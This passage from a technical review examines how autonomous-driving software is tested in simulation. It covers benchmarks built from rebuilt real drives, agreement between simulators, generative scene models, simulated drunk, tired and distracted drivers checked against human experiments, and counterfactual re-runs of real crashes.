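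Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they don't claim that their results carry over to real roads. Even calling it necessary may be too strong, because a model trained on real camera images could fail in CARLA just because CARLA's images look artificial.

### LaWanle and scenes rebuilt from real drives

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) left CARLA out of their benchmark because they consider its game-engine images and few scripted scenes too easy to overfit, citing earlier work on PlanT 2.0 by Gerstenecker's group. They instead used HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that rebuild streets from recordings of real drives. When the tested vehicle leaves the recorded path, the simulators render what its cameras would see from the new position.

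The benchmark contains only ordinary turns of about 90 degrees at junctions, 269 in total. Six released models passed 36 percent on average, and the best result for any of them in any of the simulators was 68 percent. Replays of the original human drives passed between 88 and 100 percent.

Four of these models also have scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that grades four-second plans made at or near positions a human driver reached. There they succeeded on 86 to 95 percent of turns, under a stricter rule. In NAVSIM, a model never drives on from its own mistake, and in LaWanle small mistakes in direction were enough to make a model fail a turn. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, depending on the model. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost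 no effect.

Results also depended on the simulator. Five models, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, passed 64 percent of turns on the benchmark that each model's developers had used for training or for reporting results, and 36 percent on the other two benchmarks.

Part of this gap has explanations other than overfitting. HUGSIM's turns seem to be easier, since UniAD passed 57 percent of them and less than 10 percent elsewhere, although its developers had used none of the three simulators. The AlpaSim results are harder to explain without overfitting, because the three models developed on it passed 54 to 76 percent of its turns and no other model passed more than 19 percent. One of those three, garage, had trained on the collection of drives that AlpaSim's scenes come from, though not on the scenes themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that developers may still have chosen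 among versions of their models by AlpaSim score, which would be overfitting through selection.

Even the controller, the program that turns a planned path into steering, affects the results. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own policy passed half as many turns.

That policy began as openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system not designed for junctions. Training on recorded drives and then in AlpaSim raised its AlpaSim pass rate from 19 to 76 percent. Its pass rate also rose in two simulators it had not trained in, from 11 to 56 percent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 percent on HUGSIM, so skill gained in one simulator can carry over to others. About two thirds of Odyssey's scenes come from drives also in the policy's training data, but it did no better on those scenes than you would expect from other models' results.

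Further training in AlpaSim, intended to improve the policy, made it worse at turns in Odyssey. The training repeatedly pushed the car off its line so that the policy would learn to recover. It learned to recover by relying on the navigation route, which in Odyssey can lie metres away from the lane at corners. After this training, the policy managed only 2 of 12 Odyssey turns that it had previously driven cleanly. With an accurate route, it managed 11.

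Rebuilt scenes look more realistic than CARLA, but their traffic is no better. Other cars in AlpaSim and Odyssey replay recordings, and cautious policies in AlpaSim often get hit from behind. HUGSIM inserts scripted cars into 81 percent of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one at the tested vehicle. These attacks are a harsh test of avoidance, but they don't resemble a driver who hasn't noticed the car ahead.

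### The same test in two simulators

A developer can check whether a model's score depends on the simulator by running the same test in a second one. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They built the simplest scene they could in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the scene, a car drives along a straight road and one pedestrian crosses from the right.

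Five numbers define each test: the car's speed, two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting point, and the pedestrian's direction and speed. A search program looked for dangerous combinations and produced 400 tests in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect the danger. Then they ran each simulator's tests in the other simulator.

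| Outcome in the other simulator | Violations found in PreScan | Violations found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Violation again | 78 | 212 |
| Still close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| Car and pedestrian no longer came close | 106 | 24 |
| Total | 229 | 236 |

About 90 percent of the violations found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan, but only 34 percent of those found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Violations most often failed to recur because the same starting values brought the car and pedestrian close together in one simulator but not in the other, so PeVi had no nearby pedestrian to detect.

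The results from the two simulators also suggested different repairs. In PreScan, the best predictor of a violation was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's crossing direction. The only conclusion both sets of results supported was that PeVi does badly above 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes match, but the two pedestrians still wore different clothes and ran differently, and the simulators modeled the sensors differently. A busier scene would add more differences that could affect the results.

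### Keeping only the failures that recur

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) uses agreement between simulators in its search for failures. The researchers tested three learned lane-keeping systems on empty roads in three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. One of the systems was TCP, which also appears in Fail2Drive. A pre-trained version of TCP, whose image processing was trained in CARLA, failed so consistently in the new simulators that the researchers had to retrain it on data from all three.

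A test fails if the middle of the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the middle of its lane. The search begins with random roads, then repeatedly alters their bends and combines parts of different roads. In an early version of the paper, Sorokin and colleagues describe how it scores a road $x$ in two simulators:

$$\big(f_1(x),\; f_2(x),\; |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|,\; f_a(x)\big)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure how far the car strays in each simulator, and $f_a$ measures how much the road differs from earlier ones. The search favours new kinds of road on which the car strays far, and by a similar amount, in both simulators. The researchers then run a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator and call a failure valid only if it recurs every time. "Valid" therefore means that the failure occurred in all three simulators, and nobody drove these roads in a real car.

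On average, 70 percent of the failures that the ensembles found were valid, compared with 47 percent for searches in a single simulator. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a failure from an ensemble has already occurred in two simulators and has to recur in only one more to count as valid, rather than two.

The number of valid failures is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the ensembles' advantage is less consistent. For DAVE-2, the oldest of the three systems, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best ensemble. For TCP, two of the three ensembles found significantly more than the single simulators did.

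The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of DAVE-2's failures were valid, compared with only about a quarter of TCP's. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80 percent of failures valid. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey differ mainly in their physics, which helps expose steering faults, while BeamNG and Udacity differ more in their images. A developer may not know in advance which kind of fault a system has, and therefore which pair to use.

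### What agreement throws away

Suppose that a share $r$ of all tests would fail on a real road. Each simulator reproduces a real failure with probability $d$ and produces a false one with probability $e$. If $k$ simulators make their mistakes independently, and the developer keeps only failures that occur in all of them, the share of those failures that are real is

$$\frac{r\,d^k}{r\,d^k + (1-r)\,e^k}$$

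Take 1,000 tests, of which 100 would really fail, with $d = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$. These numbers are made up, but they show how quickly real failures disappear:

| Simulators | Real failures kept | False alarms kept | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2 | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

With three simulators, almost every remaining failure is worth investigating, but the developer has also discarded nearly half of the real ones. This is reasonable for a team with more bug reports than it can investigate, but dangerous if the team treats the discarded tests as passed.

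In an example from Sorokin and colleagues, a lane-keeping system drove a 70-metre road with three bends. It left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but stayed in it in Udacity. Their rule treats this failure as invalid, although two of the three simulators produced it. They noticed that Udacity's car steers less sharply than the others, so the disagreement may come from the car rather than the driving system. Only a test with the real car could show which simulator was right.

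They also trained a program to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and skipping those roads made the search more productive. However, most of the skipped roads were borderline cases, where a small difference in a real car's tyres or steering could decide whether it passed or failed.

Some failures can occur in only one simulator because the others lack whatever causes them. In 38 of Borg and colleagues' tests, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC. PreScan's strength is physics, while Pro-SiVIC's is accurate sensor models, so some of these misses may well be real failures. A rule that counts only failures found in both simulators would discard all 38. Similarly, a planner that can't cope with drunk drivers will fail only in a simulator that has them, such as HDSim, which runs in CARLA.

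Agreement between simulators also does not rule out mistakes they share. If the simulated drivers in three simulators all brake for a car that cuts in, tests in all three will show that cutting in is safe. A flawed rule for passing a test can cause the same problem. Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, show a CARLA test in which the car drove through a red light and passed. The test checked only whether the car had stayed in its lane, so repeating it with the same check in other simulators would not have caught the error.

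A developer can avoid most of this loss by using agreement between simulators to decide which failures to investigate first, and keeping the rest. If a failure occurs in only one simulator, the next step is to find out what that simulator includes that the others don't. For example, a missed pedestrian is worth testing on a closed track if it occurs in the simulator with the better sensor model, but a crash that disappears when the tyre model improves probably isn't.

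### Simulators that generate their scenes

A generative simulator produces a scene frame by frame from patterns it has learned from video, whereas a scripted scene needs a programmer and a rebuilt one needs a recording. In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative simulator called the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026), adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3. According to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second and keeps the scene consistent for minutes while a user moves through it.

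Waymo trained its version further so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it by specifying how the tested vehicle drives, by rearranging the road, signals and other road users, or by describing a scene in words. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a fire, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Others are closer to everyday danger, such as a car coming the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road and a broken-down truck blocking the street. Waymo argues that most simulation models are trained only on their companies' own road data, while Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos and can show things the fleet has never encountered.

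The announcement also compares the model with simulators that rebuild a recorded street. In those simulators, the images break down when the tested vehicle strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the missing parts. Waymo's model generates those parts. This would be useful for a benchmark like LaWanle, in which cars often leave the recorded path, but the generated parts are guesses.

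The published evidence for all this consists of demonstrations that the scenes look convincing and follow the engineers' instructions. Waymo gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or for how often its driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as on the road. Waymo also doesn't explain in the announcement how other drivers decide what to do when the tested vehicle brakes or cuts in, and none of the examples there includes a distracted or drunk driver.

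Waymo could test the model on ordinary scenes fairly easily. It could give the model the first few seconds of a recorded drive, have it generate the rest, and compare the generated sensor data and the software's decisions with those from the real drive. Repeating this over thousands of drives would give an error rate, the sort of evidence that official rules for qualifying simulators are concerned with. The elephant scene would be much harder to test, since Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants. A good match on ordinary streets wouldn't guarantee a good match there.

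The strange scenes also matter less than they seem to. A scene with an elephant in an American city has an exposure weight close to zero, so even a large error in it would hardly change the average failure rate. A driver looking down at a phone while the car ahead is stopping is a less striking scene but a far more common one.

Driving software could overfit to generated scenes as it can to CARLA's. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo uses generated scenes to train its software on rare situations, and Waymo's announcement says that they also provide "a more rigorous safety benchmark". If one model generates both the training scenes and the test scenes, software will score better on the test by relying on patterns in the model's output, such as a tendency for generated pedestrians to step back from the car.

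## HDSim and traffic with drunk, tired and distracted people

HDSim, a traffic model that runs in CARLA, simulates aggressive, cautious, drunk, tired and distracted drivers by varying what they perceive, whereas GIGAFLOW mainly varies its drivers' goals. Each HDSim driver is a competent policy that receives false information about the traffic around it, and a language model determines the errors in that information (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*).

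### How HDSim distorts a driver's view

The policy, Roach, learned to drive by trial and error. It works from a bird's-eye map of the lanes, traffic lights and nearby road users. If $o_t$ is the true map at time $t$, an ordinary Roach driver takes the action $\pi(o_t)$, while an HDSim driver takes

$$a_t = \pi\big(D_t(o_t)\big)$$

where $D_t$ is the distortion at that moment. It depends on three rules:

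- The personality rule (aggressive or cautious) stays the same for the whole drive.
- The bodily rule (drunk or tired) changes every 2,000 simulation steps.
- The attention rule (distracted) changes at random moments.

The language model GPT-4o-mini writes the rules and then the code that carries them out. According to an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), the model can choose from 16 functions that change things like an object's size, its position or the colour of a traffic light, and it has 62 handwritten scripts as examples. HDSim calls the model only three to six times per route, so it runs about as fast as ordinary CARLA traffic.

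Li and colleagues base this design on the view that people drive differently because they perceive differently, rather than because some are less able. This makes crashes easier to explain, since an engineer can compare the true map with the driver's version. The design also has some odd consequences. An aggressive HDSim driver follows closely because the car ahead looks farther away than it is, whereas most real tailgaters presumably know how close they are. A drunk HDSim driver misjudges the road but has unimpaired motor control.

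### One drunk driver and one distracted driver

A drunk driver goes through these steps:

1. At the start of the drive, the language model expands the word "drunk" into a short description of the driver.
2. It turns the description into the three rules. Personality and attention are normal here, but the bodily rule might be that straight lane markings look curved, an example Li and colleagues give.
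3. At every simulation step, HDSim picks the functions that apply to each object on the map. It bases the size of each change on the previous step, so the markings bend gradually instead of jumping.
4. Roach receives the altered map and steers skilfully along the bend. Since the real lane is straight, the car drifts sideways.
5. After 2,000 steps, the language model updates the bodily rule, and the markings may start to bend differently.

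The attention rule produces distracted driving. Li and colleagues describe distraction as late awareness and missed hazards, so the rule might show Roach the car ahead as it was one second ago. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s². One second later it has slowed to 5 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 12.5 metres, but Roach's map doesn't show the braking yet. Roach can still brake as well as before, but it starts one second late.

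The language model rewrites the attention rule at random moments. The published algorithm has no separate step that restores drivers' full attention, so a distraction seems to last until the next rewrite. Li and colleagues give the rewrite rate as 0.064 without a unit, so it is unclear how long a distraction lasts, or whether it is as brief as a real glance at a phone, which usually ends within seconds.

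### InterFuser among thirty impaired drivers

Li and colleagues ran each of ten routes in one CARLA town three times, with 30 HDSim cars at a time. They mainly tested InterFuser, a model that combines camera and lidar data. It got a perfect driving score of 100 among drivers with no distortion. The table shows the percentage drop in this score when all 30 drivers had the same style.

| Bodily state and attention | Normal personality | Aggressive | Cautious |
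|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, rested and attentive | 0 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| Drunk | 52.3 | 64.7 | 14.7 |
| Tired | 38.1 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Distracted | 35.4 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| Drunk and distracted | 31.3 | 57.0 | 24.1 |
| Tired and distracted | 60.0 | 55.3 | 46.7 |

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. InterFuser finished every route in traffic with aggressive drivers, so the 54.5 percent drop in its score is equivalent to one or two collisions with other cars per route.

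In traffic with drunk drivers, InterFuser completed 61 percent of the distance. Faultless driving over that distance would still have scored 61, so about three quarters of the drop in score comes from unfinished routes. Li and colleagues don't explain what stopped the car. A drunk driver stuck across a junction could have blocked it without a collision.

Surprisingly, drivers who were both drunk and distracted did less harm than drivers who were only one or the other. Aggressive drivers did less harm when tired, and cautious drivers did less harm when drunk. Li and colleagues suggest that driving styles can cancel each other out, for example when alcohol offsets a cautious driver's heavy braking. Chance could also explain much of this, because a single route going from full marks to zero lowers the average by 10 points, and the paper gives no margins of error.

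The researchers also tested a mixture of ten tired and distracted drivers, ten aggressive and drunk ones, and ten cautious and distracted ones. InterFuser's score fell by 36.9 percent. When all 30 drivers had the same style, it had fallen by 60.0, 64.7 and 48.3 percent, or 57.7 on average. The effect of a mixture is therefore not the average of the effects of its parts. Marginalising requires the failure rate when the tested vehicle meets one drunk driver in ordinary traffic, and a test in which all 30 drivers are drunk doesn't provide it.

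### Five other models

Li and colleagues ran five more models in three of these kinds of traffic. TFPP is TransFuser++, which also appears in Fail2Drive.

| Model | Score in normal traffic | Fall, aggressive | Fall, aggressive and drunk | Fall, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 100 | 54.5% | 64.7% | 36.9% |
| TFPP | 90.6 | 51.6% | 54.5% | 29.2% |
| AIM | 82.4 | 67.6% | 63.2% | 24.5% |
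| LMDrive | 19.8 | 21.9% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| VAD | 13.9 | 26.6% | 33.1% | 28.1% |
| ST-P3 | 5.56 | 37.1% | 31.7% | 25.9% |

The paper's abstract claims that HDSim reveals 68 percent more failures, but neither version of the paper counts failures. The number seems to come from a different measure, AIM's driving score, which fell by 67.6 percent among aggressive drivers, the largest fall in the table.

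Li and colleagues also conclude that the three weakest models perform more steadily around unusual drivers, perhaps because they account more for how road users interact. A simpler explanation is that these models' scores were already too low to fall much further. LMDrive and VAD complete only 26 and 35 percent of their routes in normal traffic, so they have fewer chances to meet a dangerous driver.

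The three stronger models provide better evidence about overfitting. In normal traffic, InterFuser leads AIM by almost 18 points. In the mixture, after the drops shown in the table, InterFuser scores 63, TFPP 64 and AIM 62. A developer who chose InterFuser for its score among attentive drivers would have gained almost nothing among impaired ones.

### Could the tested car have avoided the crashes?

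A fall in the score shows a weakness in the tested model only if a better driver would have done better. Fail2Drive checks this with a rule-based expert, but Li and colleagues have no such control. They could have run an undistorted Roach car among the same 30 drunk drivers and counted its collisions.

The HDSim experiment put one distorted driver at a time among normal ones. Each distorted driver finished all its routes and scored no more than about 13 points below the undistorted driver's 91.2. This supports the paper's claim that the distorted drivers are still competent, but it doesn't show how well a competent driver would cope with 30 of them.

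The three crashes described in detail differ in how much the tested vehicle could have done to avoid them. In one, an aggressive driver cuts in and the tested vehicle continues straight. Braking might have prevented the crash, depending on how late the other car moved over. In another, a distracted driver misses early warning signs, and the tested vehicle brakes too late. In the third, the tested vehicle brakes abruptly and a tired driver runs into it. BehaviorBench's rules wouldn't normally count this as an at-fault collision. But if the tested vehicle braked for no good reason, the crash is still useful to the vehicle's developers, because an attentive driver behind would have hidden the fault.

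Li and colleagues matched the three crashes to real ones in a US government database and concluded that the failures in their tables are likely to occur in real traffic. The matches show that crashes like these can happen, but not that HDSim produces them for the right reasons or as often as real drivers do.

### Checks against human driving

Li and colleagues tested the realism of the driving itself using INTERACTION, a public collection of recorded traffic. Five people with two or three years of driving experience labelled 3,901 recorded paths as aggressive, cautious, tired or distracted. The researchers trained three standard classifiers on these labels, then used them to classify 900 simulated paths of each style.

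The table gives the average F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a style and is usually right when it names that style. Guessing at random among four equally common styles would score about 25. ProSim is a traffic model that follows written instructions.

| Style | CARLA's built-in styles | ProSim | HDSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 82.6 | 86.5 | 97.8 |
| Cautious | 66.7 | 88.3 | 98.1 |
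| Tired | – | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| Distracted | – | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Drunk | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because nobody compared the drunk style with human data. That style caused some of the largest falls in InterFuser's score, but its only support is the language model's general knowledge of alcohol.

The distracted style did better than chance but was hard to recognise. The labels may be part of the reason, because the five people saw only how the cars moved and could not know whether a driver was tired or holding a phone. A high score therefore means that a simulated driver resembles their idea of tired or distracted driving.

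The researchers also compared average speed, average acceleration and variation in heading between real and simulated paths. For tired drivers, average acceleration matched closely. But a driver who brakes one second late can have the same average acceleration as one who brakes on time, so this comparison can't detect the delay that makes fatigue dangerous.

### Impaired drivers built from rules

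*Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (Mo, Hua and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method, without a language model. It gave CARLA's own simulated drivers one of five hazardous behaviours: speeding, driving too slowly, straddling lanes, drunk driving and distracted driving.

Their drunk driver multiplies its normal speed by a random number $r$ and draws a new one every 4 to 10 seconds:

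$$r \sim N(1,\ 0.25^2), \qquad 0.5 \le r \le 1.5$$

It also ignores some traffic signals, and drove through 27 of 53 red lights in five test runs. It doesn't weave or react late. Mo and colleagues could have made it weave, since their lane-straddling car already shifts sideways by up to 1.7 metres every few seconds, but they treated this as a separate behaviour.

The distracted driver's controls freeze once per cycle, which might last 30 seconds. Each freeze lasts 1 to 3 seconds, usually about 1.5, and the car repeats its last steering and pedal commands whatever happens ahead. In Mo and colleagues' demonstration run, the freeze lasted 10 seconds, well above their own 3-second maximum.

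Ordinary CARLA traffic ran for two hours without a collision. When every car was hazardous, lane straddling caused the most collisions (29), followed by distraction (26), drunk driving and speeding. These numbers come from five-minute runs with a single random seed. The study did not test separate driving software, so it shows that the rules cause crashes, but not how a tested vehicle would cope with the hazardous cars. Mo and colleagues validated the behaviours by confirming that the cars followed the rules set for them, which does not show whether the simulated drunk drivers behave like real ones.

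Other rule-based models treat distraction as a switch. Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, in *HMIway-env*, built one for training systems that alert inattentive drivers. At each step an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability $\beta$, and a distracted one becomes attentive again with probability $\alpha$. While distracted, the driver repeats the last action. Without alerts, the long-run share of time spent distracted is

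$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With their example values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this is 20 percent, and a distraction lasts 1.25 steps on average. The rule's weakness is that a distracted driver is equally likely to look up at every step, so very long distractions are rare. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues, 2024) mentions an alternative from 2010, in which Yang and Peng drew the distraction intervals of a car-following model from a lognormal distribution, which makes very long ones more common.

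### What experiments on people measure

Researchers have measured impaired driving directly, by giving volunteers alcohol, keeping them awake or having them text. The most common measure is weaving, which they calculate as the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP). If $y_i$ is the car's sideways position in its lane at moment $i$ and $\bar{y}$ is its average position, then

$$\text{SDLP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

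*A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies in which 182 people drove 100 kilometres on real highways, beside an instructor who had a second set of controls. Each person drove once sober and once with a blood alcohol level of up to 0.5 grams per litre, the legal limit in most countries. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (Lowrie and Brownlow, 2020) tested 30 young adults in a simulator. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles* (Faqani, Nassiri and colleagues, 2025) had 40 people follow a simulated car while doing sums, which they answered aloud or by text.

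| Condition | Measure | Unimpaired | Impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, up to 0.5 g/L, real highway | weaving | 19.6 cm | 22.1 cm |
| Alcohol, just over 0.5 g/L, simulator | braking reaction | 1.67 s | 1.76 s |
| 24 hours awake, simulator | braking reaction | 1.67 s | 2.13 s |
| Texting in free-flowing traffic, simulator | weaving (median) | 30 cm | 40 cm |

At 10 m/s, the extra reaction time adds 0.9 metres before braking for drivers who had been drinking and 4.6 metres for sleep-deprived drivers. But these averages leave out the worst moments. After a night without sleep, reaction times varied more than twice as much between people, and one participant fell asleep at the wheel and left the road. A simulated driver with a fixed delay of 2.13 seconds would never do that. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, sleep-deprived people driving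 real cars were three times as likely to stray from the lane centre, and increasingly so the longer they drove.

Phone use doesn't always make driving worse by these measures. In some of the denser traffic, Faqani and colleagues' participants weaved less when they talked hands-free. Texting drivers took longer to reach the point where the car ahead had begun to brake, 3.6 seconds compared with 2.2. The researchers attribute this to slower reactions, but it could also mean the drivers had left a longer gap to compensate.

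Glances matter more than small changes in reaction time. *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index* cites an average glance of 2.14 seconds in one texting task, with a standard deviation of 2.06 seconds, so some glances must have been far longer. *Texting While Driving*, a review of simulator studies, estimates that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for 5 seconds.

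### How well the simulated drivers match

Mo and colleagues' distracted driver roughly matches a short glance away from the road, but its freezes never exceed 3 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, counts a glance as long only if it lasts at least 3 seconds, so the simulated driver leaves out the glances most likely to end in a crash. The simulated drunk driver is less realistic because it lacks the weaving that Jongen and colleagues found in all nine studies, and its most striking habit, running half of all red lights, isn't based on any measurement.

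HDSim can produce weaving and delay, and research on eyesight gives some support to its idea of distorted perception. Martino, Castro-Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Deterioration of binocular vision after alcohol intake influences driving performance*, tested 30 people at about 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. The smallest difference in depth they could see at a distance rose from 25 to 118 arcseconds, and those whose vision deteriorated most tended to drive worse in a simulator. But this loss of precision is not evidence that straight lines look curved.

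Li and colleagues could calibrate HDSim's drunk driver with Jongen and colleagues' test. They would drive it along a straight simulated highway at 95 km/h, the speed in the real test, and adjust the distortion until the weaving matched. If a sober driver's weaving and the extra drift from alcohol are independent, their variances add, so the drift needs a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{22.1^2 - 19.6^2} \approx 10 \text{ cm}$$

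At 1.0 grams per litre, where an older study found an increase of 5.1 centimetres, the drift would be about 15 centimetres. These movements are small in a lane over 3 metres wide, so a simulated drunk driver that regularly swerves into the next lane would greatly exaggerate the effect of these alcohol levels.

A simulated driver that weaves as much as the average drunk driver would still not be as dangerous as a real one. Bassani, De Paolis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding driver behaviour after consuming conventional wines with different sulphite contents*, found few effects on driving at a blood alcohol level of about 0.5 grams per litre. Yet they cite European estimates that drivers with 0.5 to 0.8 grams per litre are five to ten times as likely as sober drivers to be in a fatal collision. Part of that gap may come from who drinks and drives, and when, but part probably comes from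 decisions that a lane-keeping test doesn't measure, such as speeding or pulling out in front of someone. In *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance*, 17 people weaved significantly more after the higher of two doses, but their confidence in their driving hardly changed.

The experiments also leave out the most dangerous drunk drivers. Researchers choose healthy volunteers, give them moderate doses and, on real roads, put an instructor beside them. A developer would have to extrapolate from these results to simulate someone at three or four times the legal limit.

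### Pedestrians who are drunk or on the phone

HDSim's styles apply only to drivers. Its method would suit pedestrians too, because stepping into the road depends on a judgement of distance and speed. In a simple model, a pedestrian steps out if the approaching car seems to leave enough time to cross the lane:

$$\frac{\hat{d}}{v} > \frac{w}{u}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is how far away the pedestrian thinks the car is, $v$ is the car's speed, $w$ is the width of the lane and $u$ is the walking speed. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. A car 28 metres away and travelling at 14 m/s will arrive in 2 seconds, so an attentive pedestrian waits. A pedestrian who last looked up from a phone one second ago still thinks the car is 42 metres away, expects to have 3 seconds and steps out. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it must start within one second to stop in time.

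A drunk pedestrian who misjudges 28 metres as 42 makes the same mistake as one looking at a phone, but the two may behave differently afterwards. The phone user may look up halfway and jump back, while the drunk one may watch the car and still misjudge it. A camera might also show the phone before the person steps out, but a simulator without images can't provide that warning.

Data on pedestrians who use phones already exist. *Impact of Smartphone Distraction on Pedestrians' Crossing Behaviour* (2018) used a virtual reality headset to study people crossing a road with a smartphone, and describes several earlier experiments. In one from 2012, Schwebel and colleagues compared people who talked on the phone, texted, listened to music or did none of these while crossing a virtual road. In another, participants pressed a button when they felt it was safe to cross. Button presses can set when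 a pedestrian steps out in the model above, but simulating a pedestrian who turns back requires data on the whole crossing.

All the alcohol experiments described above tested drivers. Martino and colleagues' results on depth perception might apply to pedestrians, but the findings on lane weaving and braking times don't. Even the Tempe crash provides little data for modeling impaired pedestrians, because investigators couldn't determine how drugs had affected the woman's crossing.

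Benchmarks seldom simulate impaired or distracted people. interPlan and Fail2Drive put pedestrians in the tested vehicle's way, but none of them are drunk or absorbed in a phone. Some of the replayed pedestrians in nuPlan and BehaviorBench were probably looking at phones when the recording car passed. Replay is still not a severe test of distraction, even though replayed pedestrians can't react to the tested vehicle, because the people recorded timed their crossings around the recording car and most of them were paying attention to it.

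## Real crashes re-run in simulation with modelled drivers

Crash records include people that ordinary driving recordings mostly lack, such as a driver who runs a red light or looks up too late. In counterfactual simulation, researchers use these records to reconstruct how everyone moved before a crash, replace one driver with a model or with driving software, and run the scene again to see whether the crash still happens. The other people usually keep their recorded movements, so researchers don't have to invent the dangerous behaviour.

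One common use is to estimate how many crashes a safety system would prevent. Researchers run each crash with and without the system, using the same model driver both times. If $P_i$ is the probability that crash $i$ still happens, the estimated benefit is

$$B = 1 - \frac{\sum_i P_i(\text{with system})}{\sum_i P_i(\text{without system})}$$

The result depends on the model driver, because the probabilities do.

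### Glances drawn from real drivers

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, measured how much the choice of model driver matters. They tested two systems on 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2, an American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' own cars. The systems were a collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself.

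A driver model based on glances represents distraction as time spent looking away from the road. A typical simulation goes through these steps:

1. The car in front repeats its recorded movements.
2. The researchers remove the following driver's own braking, so that the car carries on as it was.
3. The simulation draws a glance away from the road from a distribution measured in real drivers.
4. The model driver looks up when the glance ends, takes some time to react, and brakes.
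5. The simulation repeats this with many glances and averages the results.

The last step is marginalising over distraction, with weights that come from observed drivers instead of a designer's guess.

The estimated benefit of the warning differed greatly between driver models built on different ideas, but little between models built on similar ones. The estimate for emergency braking hardly changed from one driver model to another.

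In a made-up example, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops. The driver behind can brake at 7 m/s² and avoids a collision by starting within 2.4 seconds of that braking. Automatic emergency braking can start in time wherever the driver is looking. Suppose instead that a warning sounds after 0.8 seconds and drivers take one second to react. If the sound makes the model driver look up, the car brakes after 1.8 seconds and stops in time, but the warning may have no effect if the model driver first finishes the glance away from the road.

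The spread of glance lengths matters as well as the average. Without a warning, the driver in this example has to look up within 1.4 seconds. Glances in the texting task described earlier averaged 2.14 seconds, with a standard deviation almost as large. If every glance lasted exactly 2.14 seconds, 33 percent of the drivers who were looking away when the braking began would look up too late. If glance lengths instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average and roughly the right spread, 51 percent would. Long glances cause most of these late reactions, partly because a sudden event is more likely to fall within a long glance than a short one.

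This calculation assumes that people look away regardless of the traffic. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Bärgman, found this only partly right. Drivers adjusted their glances only modestly to short following gaps, but they looked away less often and more briefly as the time to a possible collision shrank. Random glances are therefore a reasonable model when the car ahead brakes without warning, but would exaggerate the danger of a slow approach to a queue.

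Olleja also tried generating artificial crashes from recordings that contained none. These crashes were milder than real ones and led to inaccurate estimates of a system's benefit. Developers who add distraction to ordinary driving data may therefore not get realistic crashes either.

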